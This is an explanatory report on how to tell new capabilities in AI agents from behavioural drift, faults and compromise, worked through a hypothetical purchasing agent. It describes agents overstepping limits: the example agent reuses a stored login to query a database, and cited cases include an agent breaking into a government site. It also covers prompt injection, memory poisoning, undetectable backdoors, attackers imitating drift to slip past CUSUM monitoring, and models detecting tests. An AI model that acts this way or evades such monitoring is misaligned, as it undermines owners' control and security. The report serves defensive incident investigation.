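# How to tell new capabilities in AI agents from drift and compromise

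## Unexpected behaviour in AI agents and its possible causes

An AI agent consists of an AI model and a program that lets the model take actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or access to a company's databases. Because the model produces each step only after receiving the result of the last one, an agent sometimes does things that nobody programmed or asked for. Such an action may come from a new ability, a gradual shift in the agent's behaviour, interference by an outsider or an ordinary technical fault. The right response depends on the cause. A company might keep a useful new ability, but it would treat interference as a security breach.

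A hypothetical AI agent in a manufacturer's purchasing department prepares a report every Monday on what the company has ordered and what its suppliers charge. The supplier database exports its prices to a spreadsheet each night. The agent reads that spreadsheet and a few suppliers' web pages, compares the figures with the previous week's and emails the report to the purchasing manager. It also has a command line for small calculations and a notes file that it keeps from week to week. One Monday, the prices in the report are correct but more recent than those in the spreadsheet. The log shows that the agent wrote a short script, took a login from a configuration file on the same machine and queried the supplier database directly. Nobody had taught the agent to get prices this way, and no instruction forbade it.

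Cases like this became a practical concern in 2026, when several laboratories disclosed that their own agents had taken unauthorised actions. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers the months since the July intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face and includes a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to a Philadelphia police website. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

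### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is all the code and configuration around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Some researchers call it the scaffold.

The model's share of the behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts these weights during training when the model makes mistakes, so the model learns tasks from data instead of from hand-written instructions. The model retains nothing between calls, and the same prompt can produce different answers. *Phronix* (2026) concludes that the agent can work only with what the harness gives the model at each step.

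*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop inside one such harness, and the purchasing agent could work the same way. The harness first builds the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any task. It combines a persona, the stored memory, advice on each tool, facts about the machine, rules of conduct and descriptions of particular skills. It then adds the current conversation and sends everything to the model. The model returns either the finished report or a request for a tool, for instance to open the spreadsheet. The harness carries out the request, appends the result and calls the model again. Once the accumulated text passes a set length, the harness compacts it, which may remove details.

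People outside the company write some of that text. Supplier web pages enter the loop as tool results, and so would messages from another firm's agent. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a US think tank's submission to the federal government, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) count every such channel as a possible route for an attack. They also conclude that risk depends on more than the model, since two agents with the same model can differ radically in what they read and what they are permitted to do.

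| Part | In the purchasing agent | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A general language model from an outside developer | The developer |
| System prompt | "Prepare the Monday report from current supplier prices" | The company's staff |
| Harness | The program that runs the Monday job, with its permissions and model settings | The company's staff or a software vendor |
| Tools | Spreadsheet reader, browser, command line, e-mail | The company's staff |
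| Memory | The notes file | The agent, as it works |
| Retrieved content | The nightly spreadsheet and the suppliers' web pages | Whoever writes the data or the page |
| Messages | The manager's requests and replies, or another agent's output | The sender |

This report follows *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) in distinguishing memory, which an agent builds up from its own sessions, from retrieved content, which comes from documents that people make available to it. A developer can also train a model on those documents. The knowledge is then stored in the model's weights, and no file in the workspace shows that the agent has it.

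An investigator can vary one part of an agent's setup while keeping the others the same. The audit in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) kept the system prompt, tools and search results the same and changed only the contents of the memory, which the harness inserted as a hidden message just before each question. Each trial was a fresh session with a single question, so nothing could carry over from an earlier one. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the memory accounts for the difference.

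### Why no part lists the actions in advance

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses an agent's next action as a random draw. In slightly simplified notation:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *s*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *h*ₜ )

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, *s*ₜ the system prompt, *c*ₜ whatever the harness has retrieved from memory, and *h*ₜ the recent history of the run. π is the model with its weights, and ~ means that the model assigns a probability to every possible action and the system then samples one. Suppose that when the purchasing agent needs prices, it opens the spreadsheet with a probability of 98 per cent and queries the database directly with a probability of 1 per cent. In a hundred such steps, the chance of at least one direct query is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, although nothing in the agent has changed.

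Developers of ordinary software can read the conditions under which it will act and, as Hayum and colleagues point out, test them exhaustively. For an agent, these conditions depend on the interplay of billions of parameters, which nobody can inspect directly. Checking the agent's list of tools can't replace such an inspection, because a command line alone lets the agent run any program that the model can write and the permissions allow.

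Written instructions also leave gaps. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues that much apparent autonomy is an agent filling in what people left unstated. The purchasing agent's prompt, for example, calls for current prices but doesn't specify a source. A similar but real case in June 2026 had a worse result. An OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending met blocks while looking for information and broke into an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics. According to the available accounts, nobody had asked it to enter a protected system.

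### Capability and propensity

A capability is what an agent can do when it tries, under stated conditions. A propensity is how often it does something it can do. The purchasing agent has the capability to query the database if it can write a working script with the tools and login it has. Its propensity is the share of Mondays on which it queries the database while the spreadsheet is available. The agent may have had this capability since its first day, even if its propensity was close to zero.

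The two also behave differently when researchers measure them. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many examinations, models the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = σ( *a*(θ − *b*) )

where θ is the test taker's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task and *a* the steepness of the curve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always raises it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. They let θ stand for the strength of the tendency and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

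P(success) = *A* · σ( *a*(θ − *b*₁) ) · σ( *a*(*b*₂ − θ) )

Success is now likely only between a lower limit *b*₁ and an upper limit *b*₂, and *A* scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. On average the options pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless system takes the third option and a timid one takes the first, so both get less on average than the second option pays, even if both can calculate the averages.

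Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They used deliberately easy multiple-choice questions so that lack of ability would not confuse the results. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone. This supports measuring capability and propensity separately, but it is weaker evidence about agents that work with tools for hours.

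### New ability, drift and compromise

Emergent behaviour is an action, or a pattern of actions, that nobody explicitly programmed or instructed. The term describes how the behaviour looks to the agent's owner and does not specify its cause. An action instructed by an attacker can also look emergent until someone finds the instruction.

Capability expansion means that an agent succeeds at a kind of task that its earlier version failed even under strong elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, extra attempts, tools or training that testers use to find the most a model can do. If the definition didn't require strong elicitation, a skill the earlier version already had could count as new when someone first noticed it. The direct query would be an expansion only if the agent's previous version could not have managed it with clear instructions and several tries.

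Researchers use the word "drift" in more than one way. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses it for cases where an agent's decisions "progressively deviate from design specifications without explicit parameter changes or system failures". This usefully excludes breakdowns, but the paper also counts novel strategies as drift, such as when a compliance agent starts to keep interim results in its chat history instead of its memory tool. By that definition, any new ability could count as drift. The paper's drift rates come from simulated workflows, so they do not show how common drift is in practice. For diagnosis, a narrower definition is more useful: behavioural drift is a change in an agent's propensities away from its approved baseline that no one intended and no adversary directed. The baseline is the recorded behaviour of a version that the owner has approved. A single direct query would not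 be drift, but a rise in such queries from one Monday in a hundred to one in three would be, if nobody wanted or engineered it.

An agent can drift without any change to its weights. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising distorts a stored preference, because each summary drops detail and may strengthen what is left. In the purchasing agent's notes, "the manager likes recent prices" might become "prices must be recent" and then "do not use old prices", which would lead the agent to reject a spreadsheet from the night before.

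An agent is compromised when a party without authority over it redirects it through its inputs, memory, tools, configuration or weights. A common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent processes. Hayum and colleagues describe a malicious page that leads a purchasing agent to accept grossly inflated prices. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory may keep control for much longer, because the harness feeds the planted text back to the model in later sessions.

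Capability expansion concerns what an agent can do, drift concerns what it tends to do, and compromise concerns who directed it. One event can therefore involve all three. A new model version might enable an agent to write database scripts, months of summarised notes might make it more likely to look for fresher prices, and hidden text on a supplier's page might contain the instruction that triggers the action. An investigator who finds the hidden text has found a compromise, but has not shown that the old model could have carried out the instruction or that the notes did not contribute.

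### Faults and configuration changes

Many unexpected behaviours have ordinary causes. The nightly export may have failed, an administrator may have widened the agent's permissions, or the vendor may have replaced the model without changing the product name. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* describes a harness as including the choice of model, the sampling settings, the limits on output length and the rules that send each subtask to a particular model. An authorised person can change any of these for good reasons and unintentionally alter the agent's behaviour. Such a change is usually easy to check because it can be traced to a date and a person.

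A fault in a test may explain only part of an agent's unexpected behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Live Science. The institute had misconfigured some of the tasks, which made the objective very hard to reach in the intended way, or impossible to reach at all. Some agents then looked for other routes, including some outside the scope of the test. Correcting the tasks would remove the obstacle but not the agents' tendency to look for such routes, which could reappear when they met a different obstacle.

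### Cause and acceptability

Whether an action is acceptable is a separate question from what caused it, though public debate often conflates the two. The Indian Express reported a disagreement over whether the disclosures of summer 2026 showed a new cybersecurity risk or failures of alignment, in which an AI pursues its objective in violation of its intended constraints. "Alignment failure" in that sense is a judgement about the conduct and doesn't identify its cause. The agent may have broken its constraints because a new ability made it possible to do so, or because its tendencies had shifted over several months.

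Each cause can produce results that the owner would accept and results that the owner would not, as these invented cases from the purchasing department illustrate:

| Cause | Acceptable result | Unacceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | A new version reconciles invoices in several currencies, which the old one could not do | A new version can get past the login page of the payroll system, and does |
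| Drift | The weekly summary grows shorter over several months, and readers lose nothing they need | The agent gradually stops checking prices against a second source, and errors reach the report |
| Compromise | Hidden text on a supplier's page adds a joke to the report, which stays accurate | Hidden text on a supplier's page makes the agent recommend an inflated price |
| Fault or configuration change | A new schedule delivers the report an hour early | The nightly export fails, and the report gives last month's prices as current |

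The joke is hard to classify. A manager can accept the report that contains it, but the company still has a security problem, because the page that carried the joke could carry a payment instruction the following week. The direct database query could go in either column, depending on the login the agent used. If it was a read-only account for reporting staff, the company may decide to make the shortcut official. If it was an administrator's account, getting the prices right does little to justify using it.

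## Why an action alone does not reveal its cause

The log of the purchasing agent's direct database query contains a script, a login and a time. It would contain the same three things whether the cause was a new capability, drift, a configuration fault or compromise. The investigator therefore has to work out how far each piece of evidence favours one explanation over the others.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

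Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change the probability of an explanation. For a possible cause *C* and a piece of evidence *E*,

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*E*)

P(*C*) is the prior, the probability of the cause before the evidence came in. P(*E* | *C*) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if *C* is the cause. P(*C* | *E*) is the posterior, the probability of the cause once the evidence is in. P(*E*) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the causes under consideration. It drops out when an investigator compares two causes:

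P(*C*₁ | *E*) / P(*C*₂ | *E*) = [ P(*E* | *C*₁) / P(*E* | *C*₂) ] × [ P(*C*₁) / P(*C*₂) ]

The fraction in the first brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence helps distinguish two causes only if it is more probable under one than under the other. When the ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks. For example, the agent's correct prices do almost nothing to identify the cause, even if they impress the purchasing manager, because a skilled agent, a drifting agent and an agent under an outsider's instructions would all get correct prices from the database.

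### The purchasing agent in numbers

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the company has just installed a new model version, so a new capability seems the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.60. Drift has a probability of 0.30, a configuration fault 0.08 and compromise 0.02.

| | New capability | Drift | Configuration fault | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
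| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood of the direct query | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Posterior | 0.641 | 0.256 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Likelihood that the query text matches an untrusted page | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Posterior | 0.177 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.662 |
| Likelihood that the action vanishes without the page | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Posterior | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.946 |

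The direct query is more likely under compromise than under any other cause, because an attacker who planted an instruction would want the agent to carry it out. Its likelihood under compromise times the prior is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The sum of these products over all four causes is 0.468, so the posterior for compromise is 0.016 / 0.468, or about 3 per cent. This is barely above the prior of 2 per cent, because the query is only 1.6 times as likely under compromise as under a new capability, and a new capability was 30 times as probable to begin with.

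The investigator then finds a record showing that the agent copied the text of the query from a supplier's web page, which the company does not control. Such a match would be rare under the other causes, so the probability of compromise rises to about 66 per cent. Finally, the investigator runs a counterfactual replay, repeating the episode without the page. The agent opens the spreadsheet as usual, and the probability of compromise rises to about 95 per cent.

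The same evidence does little to distinguish a new capability from drift. Drift was half as probable as a new capability before the evidence and four-fifths as probable after it. If the investigator cared mainly about that distinction, giving the agent's previous version the same task would be a better use of time.

Investigators rarely have good figures for the prior. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports one real base rate, from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. In In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95 per cent involved no attacker. With a prior of 5 per cent for compromise and the other priors reduced in proportion, the three posteriors for compromise would be 8, 83 and 98 per cent. The choice of prior therefore matters much more after the first piece of evidence than after the third. The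 base rate is a rough guide, because those incidents predate most of today's agents and an attack that nobody recognised would count as an accident.

The calculation also assumes that only one of the four causes is at work, although an event can have several. An investigator who suspects that hidden text exploited a new skill can add the combination as a fifth explanation, with its own prior and likelihoods. Leaving an explanation off the list gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

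### When one fact counts twice

The table multiplies the likelihoods, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the cause, one piece does not change the probability of the next. The copied text and the replay may well violate this assumption. For example, the supplier's page might be an innocent help page with a sample database query, which the agent copied because its new model knew how to use it. In a replay without the page, the agent would have nothing to copy, so the query would probably disappear even though no outsider had redirected the agent.

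The exact calculation uses the probability of each new piece of evidence given the cause and all the earlier evidence. Once the investigator knows that the agent copied the text, the chance that the action vanishes might be 0.9 under every cause. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the probability of compromise would stay at 66 per cent. If the chance were 0.5 under the three innocent causes but still 0.9 under compromise, the probability of compromise would rise to 78 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is too high in both cases because it comes from counting the agent's reliance on the page twice. Evidence about the passage would help more, such as whether its author hid it from human readers or addressed it to AI agents.

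### Backdoors that no practical test can find

More evidence can't help distinguish two causes if every available observation is equally likely under both. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen when a customer pays an outside firm to train a model. The firm may plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output when someone alters the input in a secret way. In the paper's example, a bank orders a classifier that approves or rejects loans, and the firm can get any applicant approved by changing a few details of the application.

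The proof treats a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For every such test *T*, the difference

| P(*T* flags the backdoored model) − P(*T* flags the honest model) |

must be negligible. A test that flags backdoored models at any useful rate must then flag honest ones at almost the same rate, which makes its likelihood ratio close to 1.

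One of the two main theorems assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that an examiner who can send inputs to the model but not look inside it cannot distinguish from the original. Finding even one input on which the two models differ would take an impractical amount of computation.

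In the other theorem, the examiner has the complete model, including its weights, and the training data. The theorem applies to a specific training method for networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another type of one-layer network under a different hardness assumption.

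These results don't show that current language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that anyone knows how to plant one that would withstand a full inspection of such a model. The theorems are about classifiers and rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. Developers of language models also start from random weights and then adjust many layers through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors that survive full inspection would also survive further training of that kind.

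An incident investigator may also know more than the examiner in the theorems, who has no example of an input that activates the backdoor. If a model has already misbehaved and the company kept a record of the run, that record may contain the activating input. For the backdoors that full inspection does not detect, one such input lets an observer activate the backdoor on any other input.

Later work partly closed the gap to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result for full inspection to any training method, provided that the model is obfuscated after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. The backdoored models are compared with honest models that were also obfuscated, so the result does not cover a model whose developer releases the weights unchanged after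 training. The paper also outlines a scheme for language models that uses ideas from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data. The attacker might, for instance, add examples that pair a trigger with a harmful response. If the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

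Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule was hard to learn, both sides' models scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. This result rules out one way of hiding a trigger rule cryptographically, but only if the defender has representative examples of triggers. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

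Detectors find many simpler backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. But an attacker who knew the detector's selection rule could train the model so that the trigger no longer ranked first. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that feeds a model's output back to it as the next input. It found backdoors in five of six fine-tuned models and missed one architecture entirely. Six models are too few to establish a general detection rate, and an attacker can choose an architecture on which the test fails. If the five-in-six rate did hold in general and the test never raised a false alarm, a clean result would cut the odds of a backdoor by a factor of six.

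### Faults and attacks in control systems

Control engineers studied a similar problem in power grids and water networks, where a computer reads sensors and sends commands to generators, pumps and valves. A strange reading may come from a broken part or from an intruder. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe such a plant with equations that have, in slightly simplified form, two lines:

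d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*
*y* = *Cx* + *Du*

Here *x* is the state of the plant, such as its pressures and flows, and *y* is the set of sensor readings. The unknown disturbance *u* can represent a genuine failure or an attack, and the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* describe how the parts affect one another. An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces from one starting state match those of an undisturbed plant from some other starting state:

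*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*

Two disturbances that act on different components can also produce identical readings. One may be a leak and the other a theft, since the model represents failures and attacks by the same term. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe an attack that steals water from a reservoir without leaving any trace in the readings. Their attacker knows the entire state of the plant, which few real intruders would. Against such an attacker, even injecting a secret test signal gives the operator no advantage. Following the readings over time does help, because the attacker then has to imitate the plant's dynamics from moment to moment as well as produce plausible values.

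What separates the two causes is knowledge of what each is able to do. In Roy and Dey's *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023), an attacker can act only through the plant's command channel, and engineers know from earlier failure analysis how faults affect it. In a simulated plant with two variables, an attack pushes the variables in the ratio 3 to 2, and a fault pushes them in the ratio 2 to 5. A filter estimates the unknown push *η*, and the method compares two distances:

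*M*(*η*) = distance from the possible attacks − distance from the possible faults

A positive *M* indicates a fault, and a negative *M* indicates an attack. When an attack can affect the plant exactly as a fault would, *M* is zero and the method can't tell which occurred. Roy and Dey call such attacks "fault-mimicking". They also assume that a fault and an attack never happen together and that nobody has tampered with the sensor readings.

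Where data are measured also affects whether engineers can tell an attack from a fault. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* that the effects of faults and attacks are "often similar and can be mutually masking". The control station has data on the commands it sent and the readings it received, but an intruder on the network can change either in transit, and in the station's data the effects of these changes mix with those of physical faults. Equipment at the plant has data on the commands that arrived and the readings before they were sent. If engineers also know the station's intended reference signal, they can use these data to separate the attack from the fault. In this model, any attack that changes the plant's behaviour is detectable from the plant's side.

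To find the cause of an action, the purchasing agent's owner would need to know who could have changed the information the agent used. A supplier can edit its own web page but cannot edit the company's configuration file unless it has broken in, so an administrator's recorded change to that file suggests that the supplier was not the cause. The text that reached the model is also better evidence than the agent's report of what it read, because an attack may have affected the report.

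The parallel is imperfect because the likelihoods are harder to estimate for an agent than for a pump. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) notes that machine faults obey the laws of physics, whereas attacks need not, and engineers can exploit that difference. Investigators have no comparable laws for how an agent drifts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds that AI agents have "no stable behavioral anchor" comparable to a person's fingerprint.

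### What a skilled analyst can tell from behaviour

A single action is often enough to recognise a crude attack. Suppose the purchasing agent copied the payroll table to a server on a list of known criminal addresses. If that action had a probability of 0.2 under compromise and 0.0001 otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 2,000, enough to raise the probability of compromise from a prior of 2 per cent to about 98 per cent. A known attack signature is also strong evidence because analysts have seen the pattern in earlier attacks and almost never in ordinary work.

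Analysts also owe much of their success to evidence other than behaviour. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operators of small, distributed power sources investigate failures. Physical measurements alone do not separate faults from attacks accurately enough, so teams of analysts combine them with software logs and trace how data moved through the control programs, which takes a lot of manual work. Brennen warns that finding the cause of a failure in an AI system can take weeks.

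The objection fails when an adversary imitates an innocent cause. Suppose the chance that the purchasing agent queries the database directly on a Monday rises by one percentage point a week, from 1 per cent to 33 per cent over 32 weeks. Accumulating notes could produce that rise, but so could a supplier who edits a web page a little each week to make the spreadsheet seem less reliable. If the attacker matches the rates that drift would produce, each Monday's result has the same probability under both causes. The likelihood ratio is then 1 every week, and the product over 32 weeks is still 1, so the counts alone would not help an analyst tell the two causes apart.

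Attackers also have reason to imitate slow change, because genuine faults can develop slowly, as the one in Roy and Dey's simulation does. Designers of detectors have sometimes ignored the possibility that an attacker will imitate a fault. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, criticises an earlier method of distinguishing attacks from brief sensor faults because it did not account for an attacker who imitates such a fault. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could also target the diagnosis itself by flooding the control station with false fault alarms while the plant runs normally.

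To imitate drift, an attacker needs patience and some knowledge of how the agent would drift, and the attack must eventually achieve something. If the purchasing agent's new habits all favour one supplier, that pattern is more probable under compromise than under drift, although drift could produce it by chance. The attacker must also disguise every trace the analyst can examine, including copies of the supplier's page the company has stored on another machine.

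An analyst's good record is weak evidence against such imitation, because when a company classifies a successful imitation as drift, nobody counts it as a mistake and the analyst cannot learn from it. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, advises companies to work out in advance where normal behaviour could mask a compromise. He also warns that evidence nobody collected before an incident does not exist afterwards. If the company overwrote its copy of the supplier's page every Monday, even an excellent analyst would have only the 32 weeks of counts.

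## Detecting and measuring a change in behaviour

Before explaining why the purchasing agent queries the database directly, the company has to establish that the agent does so more often than before. A single direct query can't show this, because it could happen by chance. The company needs to measure the approved agent's behaviour and set a rule for deciding when later behaviour differs from that baseline by more than chance would explain.

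### Building a baseline

The company starts with a fixed set of tasks taken from twenty past Monday reports. For each report, it stores everything the agent read, including the spreadsheet, the suppliers' pages and the notes file. It also sets up a copy of the supplier database so that test runs can't disturb the real one. Prices and web pages change every week, so reports from two live Mondays may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. With stored inputs, any difference has to come from the agent, the machines it runs on or chance.

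To measure how much results vary by chance, the company runs each task ten times from the same starting state, for a total of 200 runs. These runs can still miss rare behaviour. An action that never occurs in 200 runs could have a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

It then counts what the agent did. The invented figures below compare the approved version with a new one on the same tasks. Direct queries are more common in these figures than on ordinary Mondays because some of the stored tasks include a late spreadsheet.

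| Measure | Approved version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a direct database query | 4 of 200 | 14 of 200 |
| Runs in which the agent refused the task | 2 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Runs that ended in an error | 6 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Runs that used the command line | 120 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| Median number of tool calls per run | 9 | 9 |

The company keeps the full trace of every run as well as the counts, so that it can later count something nobody thought of at the start. It should also compute the same frequencies from live runs, even though their inputs vary, because a model may behave differently in real use than in tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, mentions models that detected when someone was testing them.

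### Comparing two windows

A two-sample test compares the behaviour in two windows, in this case the 200 runs of each version. For a difference between two rates, a common choice is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two observed rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of runs and *p* the rate in both windows combined. For the direct queries, *p*₁ is 0.02, *p*₂ is 0.07 and *p* is 0.045, so *z* = 0.05 / 0.0207, or about 2.4. If nothing had changed, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only about 5 per cent of comparisons. The company can therefore treat the rise as real, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The increase in command-line use gives a *z* of only 1.1, which chance could easily produce.

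A test of this size will detect a rise in the true rate from 2 to 7 per cent only about two times in three. It also assumes that the runs are independent. If all ten additional queries came from one of the twenty tasks, the company would have learned little about the agent beyond that task.

False alarms add up as a company runs more tests. If each of five independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one per comparison is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A company that repeated the comparison every week would expect two or three false alarms a year from each measure.

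### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A sequential test is better suited to weekly monitoring because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. The British statistician E. S. Page published one of the best-known, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running score:

*S*₀ = 0
*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)
Alarm when *S*ₜ ≥ *h*

Here *x*ₜ is the count in week *t*. The allowance *k* lies between the count expected at baseline and the count expected after a change worth detecting. The score grows when counts exceed *k* and shrinks when they fall below it, but it never drops below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay detection of a later rise. A higher threshold *h* gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

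Suppose the company runs the twenty tasks once each week and counts the runs with a direct query. At the baseline rate of 2 per cent it expects 0.4 such runs a week, and at 7 per cent it expects 1.4. It sets *k* to 1 and *h* to 3. An alarm might then develop like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries, *x* | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Score, *S* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 (alarm) |

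A simpler rule would be to raise an alarm in any week with three or more direct queries. If the runs are independent, the two rules perform as follows:

| | Three or more in one week | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 141 weeks | 520 weeks |
| Chance of a false alarm within a year | 31 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Average time to detect a rise to 7 per cent | 6.2 weeks | 6.6 weeks |
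| Chance of detecting the rise within ten weeks | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

CUSUM detects the rise about as quickly and raises less than a third as many false alarms, but only if the baseline stays fixed. If the rate of direct queries rises by one percentage point a week and the company compares each week only with the one before, it may never notice, even when the agent is far outside the approved version's normal range. A rise from 10 to 11 per cent, measured on 200 runs each week, gives a *z* of only about 0.3.

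### Concept drift, concept evolution and adversaries

Data-stream learning is the study of programs that classify items as they arrive, while the right answers may change. For example, a program might sort customers' e-mails into "billing" and "delivery". In concept drift, a known relation changes. If *x* is an e-mail and *y* its correct category, then

P_old(*y* | *x*) ≠ P_new(*y* | *x*)

This would happen if the billing department took over all complaints about lost parcels, so the same e-mail now belonged in a different category. In concept evolution, a new class appears. For example, customers might start writing about a newly launched product for which the program has no category.

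Both ideas apply to agents if *x* stands for the agent's situation and *y* for its action. A rise in direct queries when the spreadsheet is available resembles concept drift. If the agent starts e-mailing suppliers to ask for discounts, the change resembles concept evolution, because the baseline has no row for that action. A table of known actions would not capture it unless the company also counted actions that fit no row. Detectors for new classes often look for groups of items that are far from all known classes and close to one another, and an investigator can search an agent's traces in the same way.

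Other parts of the theory carry over less well. A program that sorts e-mails often receives the correct category later, for instance when an employee moves a message, so its owner can track its error rate. For many of an agent's actions, nobody ever establishes what the correct action was. A stream learner should also adapt to the new relation and forget the old one, whereas an agent's owner needs to keep the approved behaviour as a fixed reference.

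Later work on adversarial drift covers opponents who change the data on purpose. An opponent may alter messages until the program misclassifies them, or feed it misleading examples so that it adapts in the wrong direction. A company that recalculates its agent's baseline from the previous month's behaviour is vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation, because an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour a little each month also shifts the baseline. Even a fixed baseline can miss a steady increase. With *k* set to 1, exactly one direct query every week never raises the CUSUM score, although that is two and a half times the expected number.

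### Measures designed for agents

Rath proposes a single number, the Agent Stability Index, for systems in which several agents work together. It combines twelve measures in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

*C* is the average of three measures of consistency, such as the similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs. *T* covers which tools the agents use, in what order and with what settings. *I* covers coordination between agents, and *B* covers output length, types of error and how often a person has to step in. Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, then calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and counts an agent system as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

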